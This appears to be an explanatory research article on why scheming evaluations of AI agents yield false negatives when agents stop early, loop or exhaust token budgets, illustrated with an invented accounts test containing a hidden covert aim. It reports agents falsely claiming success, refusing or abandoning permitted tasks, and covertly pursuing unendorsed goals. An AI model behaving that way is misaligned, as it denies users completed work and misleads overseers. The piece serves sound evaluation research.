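# How giving up, looping and running out of budget hide what AI agents can do in scheming tests

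## What scheming tests measure and how a capable model can fail them

In AI safety research, scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that an AI system's developer or user does not endorse, while appearing to comply. Evaluators test for it by giving a language model tools and an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, adding a reason or an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal, and checking what the model does. Such a test can run for hundreds of steps, and many runs end because the model stops early, repeats itself, or reaches the evaluators' limit on text. An evaluator who scores those runs as failures may conclude that the model cannot scheme, even though it never reached the part of the test where scheming was possible.

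### Scheming, capability and propensity

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give the definition three parts. The system has goals other than those its developers intended, it conceals this, and it pursues the goals through plans of several steps. Earlier authors had used the term for something a model might do during training. Balesni and colleagues extended it to behaviour after deployment, which is the setting that most agent tests imitate. They also split the risk into three factors:

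P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it schemes)

The first factor is capability, or what a model can do when it tries, and the second is propensity, or what it tends to do unprompted.

If a developer can show that the first factor is close to zero, the product is also close to zero, and the developer doesn't need to prove separately that the model's goals are good. This is an inability argument. Developers use safety cases to argue in a structured way that a system is safe enough to deploy, and Balesni and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments in them.

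Tests of capability and tests of propensity often differ by only a few lines of instructions. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a long-term goal and hints about how to pursue it can be added or removed. Without hints, a scenario tests whether an agent schemes of its own accord; with them, it tests whether the agent can carry out a scheme. If the agent does the honest job and ignores the hidden aim, that is a real finding in a propensity test, but in a capability test it means the agent did not attempt what was being tested.

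### Agents, runs and limits

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a program that opens files or runs code, reads the result, and decides on the next call. The software around the model is called the scaffold and consists of its prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A transcript is the full log of a run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results.

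Long runs are subject to two limits on text, both measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the amount of text a model can read at one time, while the token budget is the total the agent may process before the evaluators stop the run. The budget can be many times the window, in which case the scaffold has to drop or summarise older material. Budgets differ widely between tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes budgets of 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's suite of self-contained hacking problems and up to 100 million in its simulated networks. A run can also end because it reaches a step limit, a timeout or a cap on cost, or because the agent declares the work finished.

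### An invented test

Suppose evaluators ask an agent to reconcile a company's accounts for a year. It has twelve monthly ledgers, the matching bank statements and several thousand invoices, and it must correct the errors and write a closing report. The instructions also give it a second aim, which the supervisor in the scenario would not approve and must not notice. The only opportunity to advance this aim is in the October records. The agent has a budget of 5 million tokens. A grader awards one point if the books balance, the agent has achieved the second aim and a reviewer has flagged nothing, and zero otherwise.

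A run must pass four stages to earn the point. The agent must keep working long enough to reach October, notice the opportunity, try to use it, and succeed. Noticing means that the agent's reasoning or actions reflect the opportunity. A run can score zero in the seven ways below.

| Run | What the transcript shows | Where the run failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent closes January to March, writes that the other months follow the same pattern, and submits | Keep working |
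| 2 | The agent reopens one unreadable bank statement until the budget is gone | Keep working |
| 3 | The agent works steadily and has reached August when the tokens run out | Keep working |
| 4 | The agent reconciles all twelve months, with no sign that it registered the October opportunity | Notice |
| 5 | The agent's reasoning mentions the opportunity, and the agent leaves it alone | Try |
| 6 | The agent acts on the opportunity and the reviewer flags it | Succeed |
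| 7 | The agent meets the second aim unnoticed, but one ledger total is wrong | Succeed, though only the bookkeeping failed |

Of the seven runs, only Run 6 is direct evidence against the agent's covert ability, and a single failed attempt is weak evidence. In Run 7 the agent demonstrated the ability but was scored zero. Runs 1 to 3 ended before the test had properly begun.

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a 20,000-line invoice export against purchase orders. If the final ledger is wrong, a score for the whole task doesn't show whether the agent miscalculated an adjustment or dropped a single invoice, which shifted every later entry onto the wrong record. The paper's benchmark therefore scores each record of a long output. At the greatest length tested, with the models' reasoning switched off, the best model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) got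 about 55% of records right on average. All-or-nothing grading would have shown only that it produced a wholly correct document in 41 of 240 cases.

### How the stages come apart in practice

Balesni and colleagues describe the ability to scheme in terms close to the last three stages. The model has to realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, decide how to respond, and carry out that response. Their list leaves out persistence, which long tasks also require. A model can fail to persist for many reasons unrelated to its covert ability.

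*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague over the company chat where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. A grader that checks for a running server would record a failure, but the run doesn't show whether the agent could have started one, because it never reached that step.

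Such early faults seem to be common. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions, and the fault that led to the failure appeared at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The sample included no scheming tests, but if they follow the same pattern, an unrelated mistake will often have spoiled the run before the agent reaches an opportunity to scheme that was placed late in the task. Failures can also start outside the model. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the component that directed the other agents, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

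Agents sometimes decline to continue a task. In pilot runs for their benchmark, Willette and colleagues found that closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the parameters, often refused the task, ended early or asked for clarification. They left those models out of the comparison. Counting the responses as wrong answers would have made commercial models appear to fail at short sums and at sorting lists. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports unexpectedly low scores on a hacking benchmark of 40 tasks, which was run ten times. When the evaluators read low-scoring transcripts, they found that some agents had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", and others had stopped making progress halfway.

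An agent can also notice an opportunity to scheme without trying to take it. Ruan and colleagues counted runs in which a model-based judge found scheming in the agent's written reasoning but none in its actions. With detailed hints, the share of such runs was 0.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 19.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share was highest when the scenario put the agent under pressure but gave it neither a long-term goal nor a hint. They also found covert actions with no trace in the reasoning, so if an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an opportunity, that doesn't prove the agent missed it.

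### Why the score alone cannot settle it

A run scores only if the agent keeps working, then notices, then tries, and then succeeds. The chance of scoring is the product of the chances of passing each stage, so very different agents can have the same chance. An agent that keeps working in only 5% of runs but passes each later stage 90% of the time has a 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 3.6%, chance of scoring. An agent that passes each of the first three stages 90% of the time but succeeds in only 5% of its attempts has the same chance. Over ten independent runs, either agent has about a 69% chance of scoring ten zeros, even though the first succeeds in 90% of its covert attempts and the second in 5%. The scores can't distinguish the two agents, and more runs of the same kind would only measure the shared 3.6% more precisely, but the transcripts would quickly show the difference.

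Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many runs, the task is most often broken. It recommends keeping a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. The same advice applies to scheming tests, but developers have less incentive to follow it because zero is the result they hope for, so they check it less.

### False negatives depend on the claim

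A false negative is a result that indicates that a capability is absent when it is present. Whether a particular zero is a false negative depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose the accounts agent scores zero in ten runs because it always gets stuck on the unreadable bank statement. One could fairly conclude that this model, in this scaffold and with 5 million tokens, seldom or never achieves the covert aim. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot achieve the aim if the same model succeeded as soon as the evaluators replaced the damaged file.

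Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for token limits in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A tight budget that halts the agent makes a benchmark score a poor measure of the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. The score may still be accurate if the benchmark is meant to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, though it might not carry over to other settings.

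AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, for example, keeps results comparable from one year's models to the next. AISI chose it knowing that larger budgets would raise the scores, and states that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. The scores can therefore be used to follow a trend, but not to set the upper limit on ability that an inability argument needs. For such an argument, Balesni and colleagues require either that elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's full ability, gets performance close to the model's limit, or that evaluators know how to extrapolate from what they observed.

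### An early obstacle in a real test

In April 2026 AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model. The evaluators openly told the model to attack simulated networks, so this was not a scheming test, but like the accounts task it required a long chain of ordinary steps before the part of interest. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so from start to finish. It could not complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that this score was little evidence of the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the network's IT sections.

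In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists all other models at 0 of 10. These results don't show whether the model already had the industrial skill in April but was blocked by the IT obstacle. Epoch AI describes the later version as much stronger, so the skill may have been new. To find out what the earlier checkpoint could do with industrial equipment, evaluators would have had to start it past the IT sections.

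## Stopping before the task is finished

An agent can miss the part of a test that matters by stopping early, even without an obstacle like the IT sections of Cooling Tower. Early termination means that an agent stops, or declares the task finished or impossible, while it still has budget and has not met the goal. In Run 1 of the accounts task, the agent did this after March.

### Forms of early termination

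Stopping early is most misleading when the agent falsely reports success. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, gives the example of an expense report with many invoices. After the agent submits one invoice, the system displays "Invoice submitted successfully", and the agent may think the whole report is complete. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined agents that act in simulated physical spaces. For the ten models it analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress at all, not even by moving closer to its goal. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of patient-advocacy tasks, 233 of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Evaluators therefore can't use the agent's closing report to tell a finished run from an abandoned one.

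An agent may instead declare the task impossible, and sometimes it is right. Models also make the opposite mistake of judging a task feasible when they will fail. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a run whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that later failed, the models answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget.

Agents also ask for help from a user who is not there, or wait for permission to go on. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project from hypothesis to results. It wrote a hypothesis, said it was stopping, and added "Ready for your next instruction." The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, included no experiments, and scored zero.

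When a real user is present, stopping to ask can be right. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a sound version and a version with a single flaw, such as conflicting evidence, that should make the agent decline or ask. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs, and this skill was largely independent of general task-solving ability. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to stop and ask, and a model trained this way may also do so in a test where nobody will answer.

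An agent can also hand the work to the user by writing out commands for them to run, even though it has the tools to run them itself. AISI uses the term "soft refusal" for such directions to the user, claims that a task is impossible, requests for help, and progress summaries after which the agent makes no more tool calls. In each case the agent stops working without openly refusing, whereas in a hard refusal it states that it will not comply.

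### How a scaffold decides that a run is over

A language model can't end a run by itself. It returns a message, and the scaffold decides what follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and the history of the run.
2. The model returns a message that contains text, a tool call, or both.
3. If there is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the history and goes back to step 1.
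4. If there is no tool call, the scaffold either ends the run or sends an automatic message telling the agent to continue, and goes back to step 1.

Suppose the accounts agent has closed March and writes "Next I will reconcile April", but attaches no tool call. If the scaffold treats a message without a tool call as a final answer, the run ends and the grader scores the books with nine months untouched. Given the same model output, a scaffold that sends a "continue" prompt gives the agent another turn, in which it can open the April ledger.

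*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes infrastructure for running many agent benchmarks, has a failure category for runs that end after the agent announces a concrete next action but before it takes it. The paper describes this as often an artefact of the scaffold. In its example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running GPT-5 mini, and the end of a turn counted as completion of the task.

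The alternative is to end a run only when the agent calls a finishing tool. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for scaffolds (also called harnesses), notes that this lets the software check for unfinished background work first. But if the model writes an introductory sentence alongside the finishing call, the scaffold can mistake that sentence for the closing message and stop the work early. It can also mistake a reply cut off in transmission for a complete one. The catalogue recommends that scaffolds record exactly one reason for the end of every turn, because otherwise a turn that failed looks the same as one that finished.

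Some scaffolds don't let the agent decide when to stop. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a controller checks whether the task environment has reached its end state. If Codex returns control before then, the controller prompts it to continue, with the conversation and files intact. This happens even in a version of the experiment where the agent is asked to stop and report when it is unsure.

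A stricter rule lets the agent finish only when it can produce evidence that the work is complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared such a rule with an ordinary controller at 66 points where the work was incomplete. The ordinary controller stopped prematurely at 40 of them and the evidence rule at none, though the evidence rule added an average of 0.9 decision turns and 4,653 tokens per run. On kinds of fault that were new to the system, the evidence rule eliminated premature stops but barely changed the number of properly supported completions (31 of 36 against 30). The comparison may understate the benefit because the agents had at most four more decisions to finish, but extra turns help only if the agent can use them to make progress.

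### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025 AISI published *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, a study of what agents did inside such a loop. AISI gave nine models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles where the agent has to find a hidden string, the flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. The models came from two developers, whom AISI anonymised as A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Within each developer's series, a higher number means a newer model.

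Each agent worked on an isolated Linux machine with tools for running Python and shell commands, disassembling and decompiling programs, and submitting a flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The agent could submit any number of wrong flags. When a message contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a prompt such as "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". The opening instructions told the agent to be tenacious and work without user input, so asking for help went against them.

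Each developer's newest model solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. However, the transcripts showed that these headline scores were partly unreliable.

Model B4 was the worst case. About 30% of its transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the refusal into the submission tool, as if it were a flag, and it called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its runs, and that it could not comment on whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had never attempted. These were hard refusals, but they show why early stops of any kind can be difficult to detect, since an agent can produce a long run with many tool calls without working on the task.

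Models A1, B2 and B3 typically made an initial attempt and then gave up. In one long message that began "My dearest friend", A1 explained that the obstacle appeared insurmountable because it had no access to the program files. B2 ended a session with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" The scaffold answered any message without a tool call with another "continue" prompt, so a run could go on long after the agent had in effect given up.

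AISI measured this resignation by message length and tool use. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 contained nearly 1,000 characters of commentary, against 100 or fewer for the other models. In a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, long messages from these three models became more common as the run went on, and tool calls tended to disappear where they appeared. Across all runs, B1, B2 and B3 included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages. AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, reports two agents below 50%. The repeated prompts also used tokens and cluttered the context window, which AISI thought might have degraded the agents' work further.

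AISI then had another language model, GPT-4.1, label individual messages from failed runs. Between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was unsolvable with the information provided, asked for more information, or told the user what to do. The newest models, A4 and B5, produced a negligible number of such messages. The result is convincing for A4, because A4 also called tools reliably throughout. However, more than 75% of B5's messages contained no commentary, and GPT-4.1 was instructed to mark empty messages as negative, so the result is less convincing for B5. B5 also still refused in some runs. A keyword search found a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

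The study shows that models failed some runs because of problems such as refusals and tool-calling errors, but not how many of those runs they could otherwise have passed. AISI labelled only ten failed runs per model and did not repeat the tests with these problems fixed. It thought B4 in particular might have scored much higher without them.

### Why agents stop early

One proposed cause is training on short examples. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained four versions of the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate the same 59,407 recorded runs of a stronger model on command-line tasks. Each version saw only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of each run. They then gave every version eight attempts at each task in a benchmark.

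Successful attempts rose from 78 with the shortest cutoff to 111 at 12,288 tokens, and levelled off at 110 with the longest. The gains were large on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors. On a task that required repairing a software build that always fails at first, the model with the shortest cutoff succeeded in two of eight attempts, and the model with the longest succeeded in seven. On a web-scraping task, the short-cutoff model never recovered after seeing the bug, and in some attempts it dismissed the faulty output as acceptable. The long-cutoff model sometimes kept correcting a working program until it broke.

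With a cutoff of 4,096 tokens, the training data also includes the end of a run only if the run was short, which may teach the model that tasks end quickly. But Dang and colleagues inferred persistence mostly from recoveries and run lengths, and did not count early stops separately. Longer cutoffs also gave the model more training text. The experiment is good evidence that training length affects persistence in one small model that learned by imitation. It is still conjecture that training length explains early stopping in the largest commercial models, whose training differs in many other ways.

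Models may also stop out of habit, because developers train chat models to answer a person and wait for a reply, and a model may do the same when it works alone. AISI's farewell messages and the research agent that was ready for its next instruction both fit this explanation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports an experiment that also fits, in which coding agents were given a tool for passing a problem to a human. Among models that tended to continue for dozens of steps without the tool, the share of runs that hit the step limit fell by 37 to 73 percentage points. The tool also created a risk that agents would hand over faults they could have fixed. The experiment shows that many agents will hand work back when the scaffold lets them, but it doesn't show that conversational training is the reason. To test that, a developer would have to vary the share of conversation in the training data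 and hold everything else fixed.

A model may also stop early because it believes its context window is nearly full, which engineers have nicknamed "context anxiety". According to Fortune (2025), researchers at the software company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even with plenty left. fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, adds that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, and that Cognition's remedy was to switch on a window of one million tokens.

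Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour. In a March 2026 post on scaffolds for long-running work, Prithvi Rajasekaran compared two remedies. Compaction replaces older parts of a run with a summary so that the same agent can continue. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover. Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because compaction alone was not enough. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further, describing the behaviour as "gone" when Opus 4.5 ran in the same scaffold.

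Engineers have tested context anxiety in practice by changing the window, the scaffold or the model, and the behaviour changed. But the posts give no counts of runs with and without the behaviour, and a reset gives the new agent a list of next steps as well as more space. Resets can also cause early stops. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes later sessions in which the agent saw the progress already made and declared the whole project finished.

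Sometimes an early stop reflects a lack of ability. In *BABA-Bench*, the agent had done nothing in only 3% of the runs that finished early. When the researchers removed the need to find a plan, the two models they tested this way could usually carry one out safely, so the main problem was finding the plan. Forming a plan is part of the ability to scheme, so an agent that stops because it can't work out what to do next has given some evidence of a limitation that matters for scheming tests, unlike an agent that stops because it misread a confirmation message.

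### Why late covert steps suffer most

A covert strategy often depends on steps late in a task, after the agent has gained access or the overseer has relaxed. If an agent has a constant chance *h* of stopping at each step, its chance of getting through *k* steps is (1 − *h*)^*k*. Suppose each month of the accounts takes 40 steps and the agent has a 0.5% chance of stopping at each one. Its chance of getting through the 360 steps before October is 0.995^360, or about 16%. If each closed month earned equal credit, the agent would still score 34% on average.

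| | 0.5% chance of stopping per step | 0.25% chance of stopping per step |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit for closed months | 34% | 55% |
| Chance of reaching October | 16% | 41% |
| Chance of closing all twelve months | 9% | 30% |

Halving the stopping rate multiplies the average credit by 1.6 and the chance of reaching the covert opportunity by 2.5. If the agent must also hide what it did in the closing report, its chance of reaching that report more than triples. The agent's covert skill is the same in both columns. Real agents don't stop at a constant rate, but any stop before October removes the whole covert score and only part of the bookkeeping score. Evaluators can't easily award partial credit for the first half of a covert plan, because it may look the same as the honest job.

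Ordinary benchmarks have the same gap between partial and full credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks and estimates how long a human would need for each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a human under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Extra computation mostly increased partial credit. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business projects, including financial work similar to the accounts task. In the longest finance projects, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 85.8% of the work packages but finished none of the 30 projects. Agents in both benchmarks failed partly because they stopped early, but also because they lost track of information or made errors that spoiled later work.

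### Early stopping in 2026 models

The newest models AISI tested dated from May 2025, and their persistence has not proved general. Liu, Su and colleagues ran five models from 2026 on 1,050 projects each. They sorted the projects by how many tokens a working reference solution had exchanged with its tools, from under 64,000 to about a million, and used the same solution to set how many tool calls each agent could make. After submitting a final answer, an agent had to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, so a stray message could not end a run.

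Of 2,826 unsuccessful runs, only 169 used up their allowance, while about 90% ended because the agent submitted a final answer. Many of those agents had done most of the work, so the researchers also counted runs in which the agent submitted an answer after meeting less than a quarter of its goals, with over half its tool calls left. These runs accounted for 2.4% of the measurable failed answers in the shortest projects and 54% in the longest, where they made up at least 36% of all runs.

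Gemini 3.8 Flash changed most, completing 78.6% of the shortest projects and 8.1% of the longest. When it submitted a failed answer in the longest projects, it typically had 96% of its tool calls left. A full context window can't explain many of these stops, because the scaffold began compaction at 200,000 tokens, well below the 480,000-token capacity, and agents often stopped before the first compaction. The models may still have stopped because of a mistaken belief about the window, since the researchers did not measure what they believed.

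Other 2026 results also suggest that some models stop early. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash in *BABA-Bench* ended before the action limit. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap reusable programs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early. These are fast, low-cost models, and there is less evidence on the strongest models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, solved 37 of 77 long command-line tasks. It identifies sustaining productive work as a main difficulty, but the completion rate doesn't show how many of the other 40 runs the agent abandoned.

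Some agents have the opposite fault and keep working when they cannot finish the task. *Knowing When to Stop* placed permanent barriers in coding tasks and recorded what agents did once they had clear evidence that they could not get past them. Without the tool for handing over to a human, agents made an average of 38.9 further tool calls. Only 20.3% stopped within ten steps, and 34% carried on until they reached the limit of 80.

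## Repeating the same actions

An agent loops when it repeats the same or equivalent actions without getting new information or making progress. An agent that never gives up can still use its whole budget this way. In Run 2 of the accounts test, the agent reopens an unreadable bank statement until its tokens run out, so it never sees the October records.

### What counts as a loop

To count loops, evaluators need a rule that two readers of a transcript would apply in the same way. A workable rule is to count an attempt as part of a loop if the agent has the same sub-goal as in its last attempt, uses the same tool on the same target, and nothing material has changed in between. Reopening the February statement and getting the same error would count. Opening the March statement wouldn't, because the target is different, and neither would reopening the February statement after someone has repaired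 it, because that is a material change.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule that software can check. A step is a looping action if it has the same tool call (ignoring differences in formatting) and the same result as an earlier step, and a run loops if it contains at least one looping action. In the paper's example, the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time.

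Exact repetition is only one of several forms that a loop can take.

| Kind of loop | How it would look in the accounts test |
|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The agent opens the February statement over and over and gets the same error |
| Paraphrased repetition | The agent asks for page 1, then pages 1 to 2, then the whole file, and gets the same error in different words |
| Alternation between two plans | The agent tries to work out the payments from the invoices, decides it needs the statement, fails to open it, and goes back to the invoices |
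| Retry loop in the scaffold | The scaffold's code keeps resending a failed request, whatever the model would have chosen |

Chen and colleagues' rule can catch an agent that alternates between actions, because it compares each step with every earlier one. Many detectors look only at consecutive actions. The coding platform OpenHands treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. To sort failed runs, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) looks for five identical actions in a row. That rule could miss an agent that alternated between two plans, and the run could be counted among 432 "abandoned" runs, which the researchers left out of their main analysis.

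Some definitions require the repeated action to have failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), for example, counts rerunning a failed action without a meaningful change. This definition would miss the server search, which worked every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also checking whether the agent's state has changed in the last *k* steps. This can catch paraphrased repetition and alternation, but someone first has to decide which changes matter.

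Looser rules for detecting loops produce false alarms. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, tried flagging three or more nearly identical actions in a row, but the rule also flagged harmless scrolling. The researchers therefore didn't try to separate loops from continued effort when leading models used all 50 steps. They trusted the rule only for a Qwen model with extreme loops, which the rule found in 60 of the model's 119 failures in one test mode.

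### When repeating an action is useful

Retrying is sensible when a fault may be temporary, but it can become pointless after several failures. Suppose a working service fails 30% of requests at random, and one service in ten is permanently down. After *k* failures in a row, the chance that the service is down is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^*k*). After one failure this is 27%, and another try has about a 51% chance of working. The chance that the next try works falls to 14% after three failures and 1.5% after five.

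An agent can have good reason to repeat an action that returns the same result. While waiting for a long calculation, it may check the status ten times and read "still running" each time. Chen and colleagues' rule would count nine of those checks as looping actions, even though the calculation is progressing. An agent may also reread a file because compaction has removed the contents from its context window. Chen and colleagues' loop rates therefore include some runs with a single harmless repeat.

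A reader can usually tell a retry from a loop by the error the agent received and what it did next. Trying again makes sense after a timeout, but not after a message that the file is damaged. An agent that is retrying sensibly waits between attempts and changes its approach after a few failures, while an agent in a loop often announces a new approach and then makes the same call again.

### Why agents repeat themselves

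A language model writes by predicting what is likely to follow the text in its context window. During a long run, more and more of that text is a record of the agent's own actions and their results. If the last twenty actions were attempts to open the same file, a twenty-first attempt fits the pattern and extends it.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied repetition in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models were given competition mathematics problems, and a response counted as looping if the same stretch of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that had supplied its training examples. If the small model had learned perfectly from the larger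 one, it would not have looped more, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning were a key cause of the looping.

They then trained small models on an artificial task to find out how such errors produce loops. The model moves from a starting point to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the move from the junction is along the correct path with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The model easily learns to return but has trouble learning which path is correct. If it can't tell the paths apart, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most likely action, so a model that always takes the most likely action goes back and forth between the start and the junction. With *n* paths and a probability *p* of returning, this happens whenever *p* > (1 −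 *p*)/*n*.

The stuck accounts agent may be in a similar position. Reopening the statement is easy and familiar. To get around the problem, the agent has to choose among many less familiar options, each of which may seem unlikely even if it would probably be right to try one of them.

Models can also loop when no option is hard to learn. In a version of the task where the training examples were split evenly among the paths, the trained model still developed slight preferences and kept them. On consecutive visits to the junction, its top-ranked option stayed the same about 80% of the time and its second-ranked option about 60%. The model never took the second-ranked option, so it was not simply copying its earlier choice. An agent with such preferences can restart its work and make the same mistake again.

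Once a loop has begun, repetition can strengthen it. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models became more confident in repeated text as they kept repeating it. They reproduced this in the artificial task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. The model behaved normally at first, but once it began looping, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant, so the strengthening depends partly on the training data.

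Making the model's choices more random reduces loops but doesn't correct what it has learned. On the hard version of the task, the more random responses were still about 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. So an agent that eventually gets out of a loop may have too little budget left for the part of a test that matters.

Agents that use tools provide similar but weaker evidence. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an agent that an independent developer, Joel Zhang, built to play Pokémon Blue. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans, even though the model could accept more than a million tokens. Google calls the observation anecdotal. The agent still finished the game, taking 406.5 hours in a run with a fixed scaffold, so a tendency to repeat actions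 doesn't always prevent success when there is enough time.

### Evidence from the goal-drift study

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a long history of one behaviour makes it harder for an agent to switch to another. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio. Its main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 rounds. It then had ten rounds to return to the main goal. The researchers measured how far its purchases and remaining holdings differed from those of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start.

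Most agents drifted further after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but in the hardest condition it often failed to sell the shares it already held. Agents generally failed to undo earlier choices more often than they made new wrong ones.

The researchers then changed the agent's history to find what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not enough to explain it. When they kept the portfolio but erased the history, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. They also tried keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Agents that had seen more of these strings were less able to return to useful work. The agents that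 had drifted most before tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this experiment only suggestive. The four models also date from 2024.

In a scheming test, a history of routine work could therefore cause a failure even without a loop. By October, the accounts agent has closed nine months in the same honest way. It may close October the same way, as in Run 4, because the pattern is strong and the covert aim appeared only once, hundreds of steps earlier. The goal-drift study didn't test covert aims, so this is an extrapolation.

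A record of past actions can also prevent repetition. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs and made two versions of each, one with the most recent tool call and its result and one without. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when it could see the record and in 48.8% when it couldn't. The agent may infer from a single entry that a step is done, but a long series of identical entries makes another repeat more likely. The agent doesn't always use the record, though. When the scaffold summarised older history, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context in a quarter of runs.

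### Repetition in older and newer models

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, a reasoning model from 2024 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The researchers read the runs and gave each one a single label.

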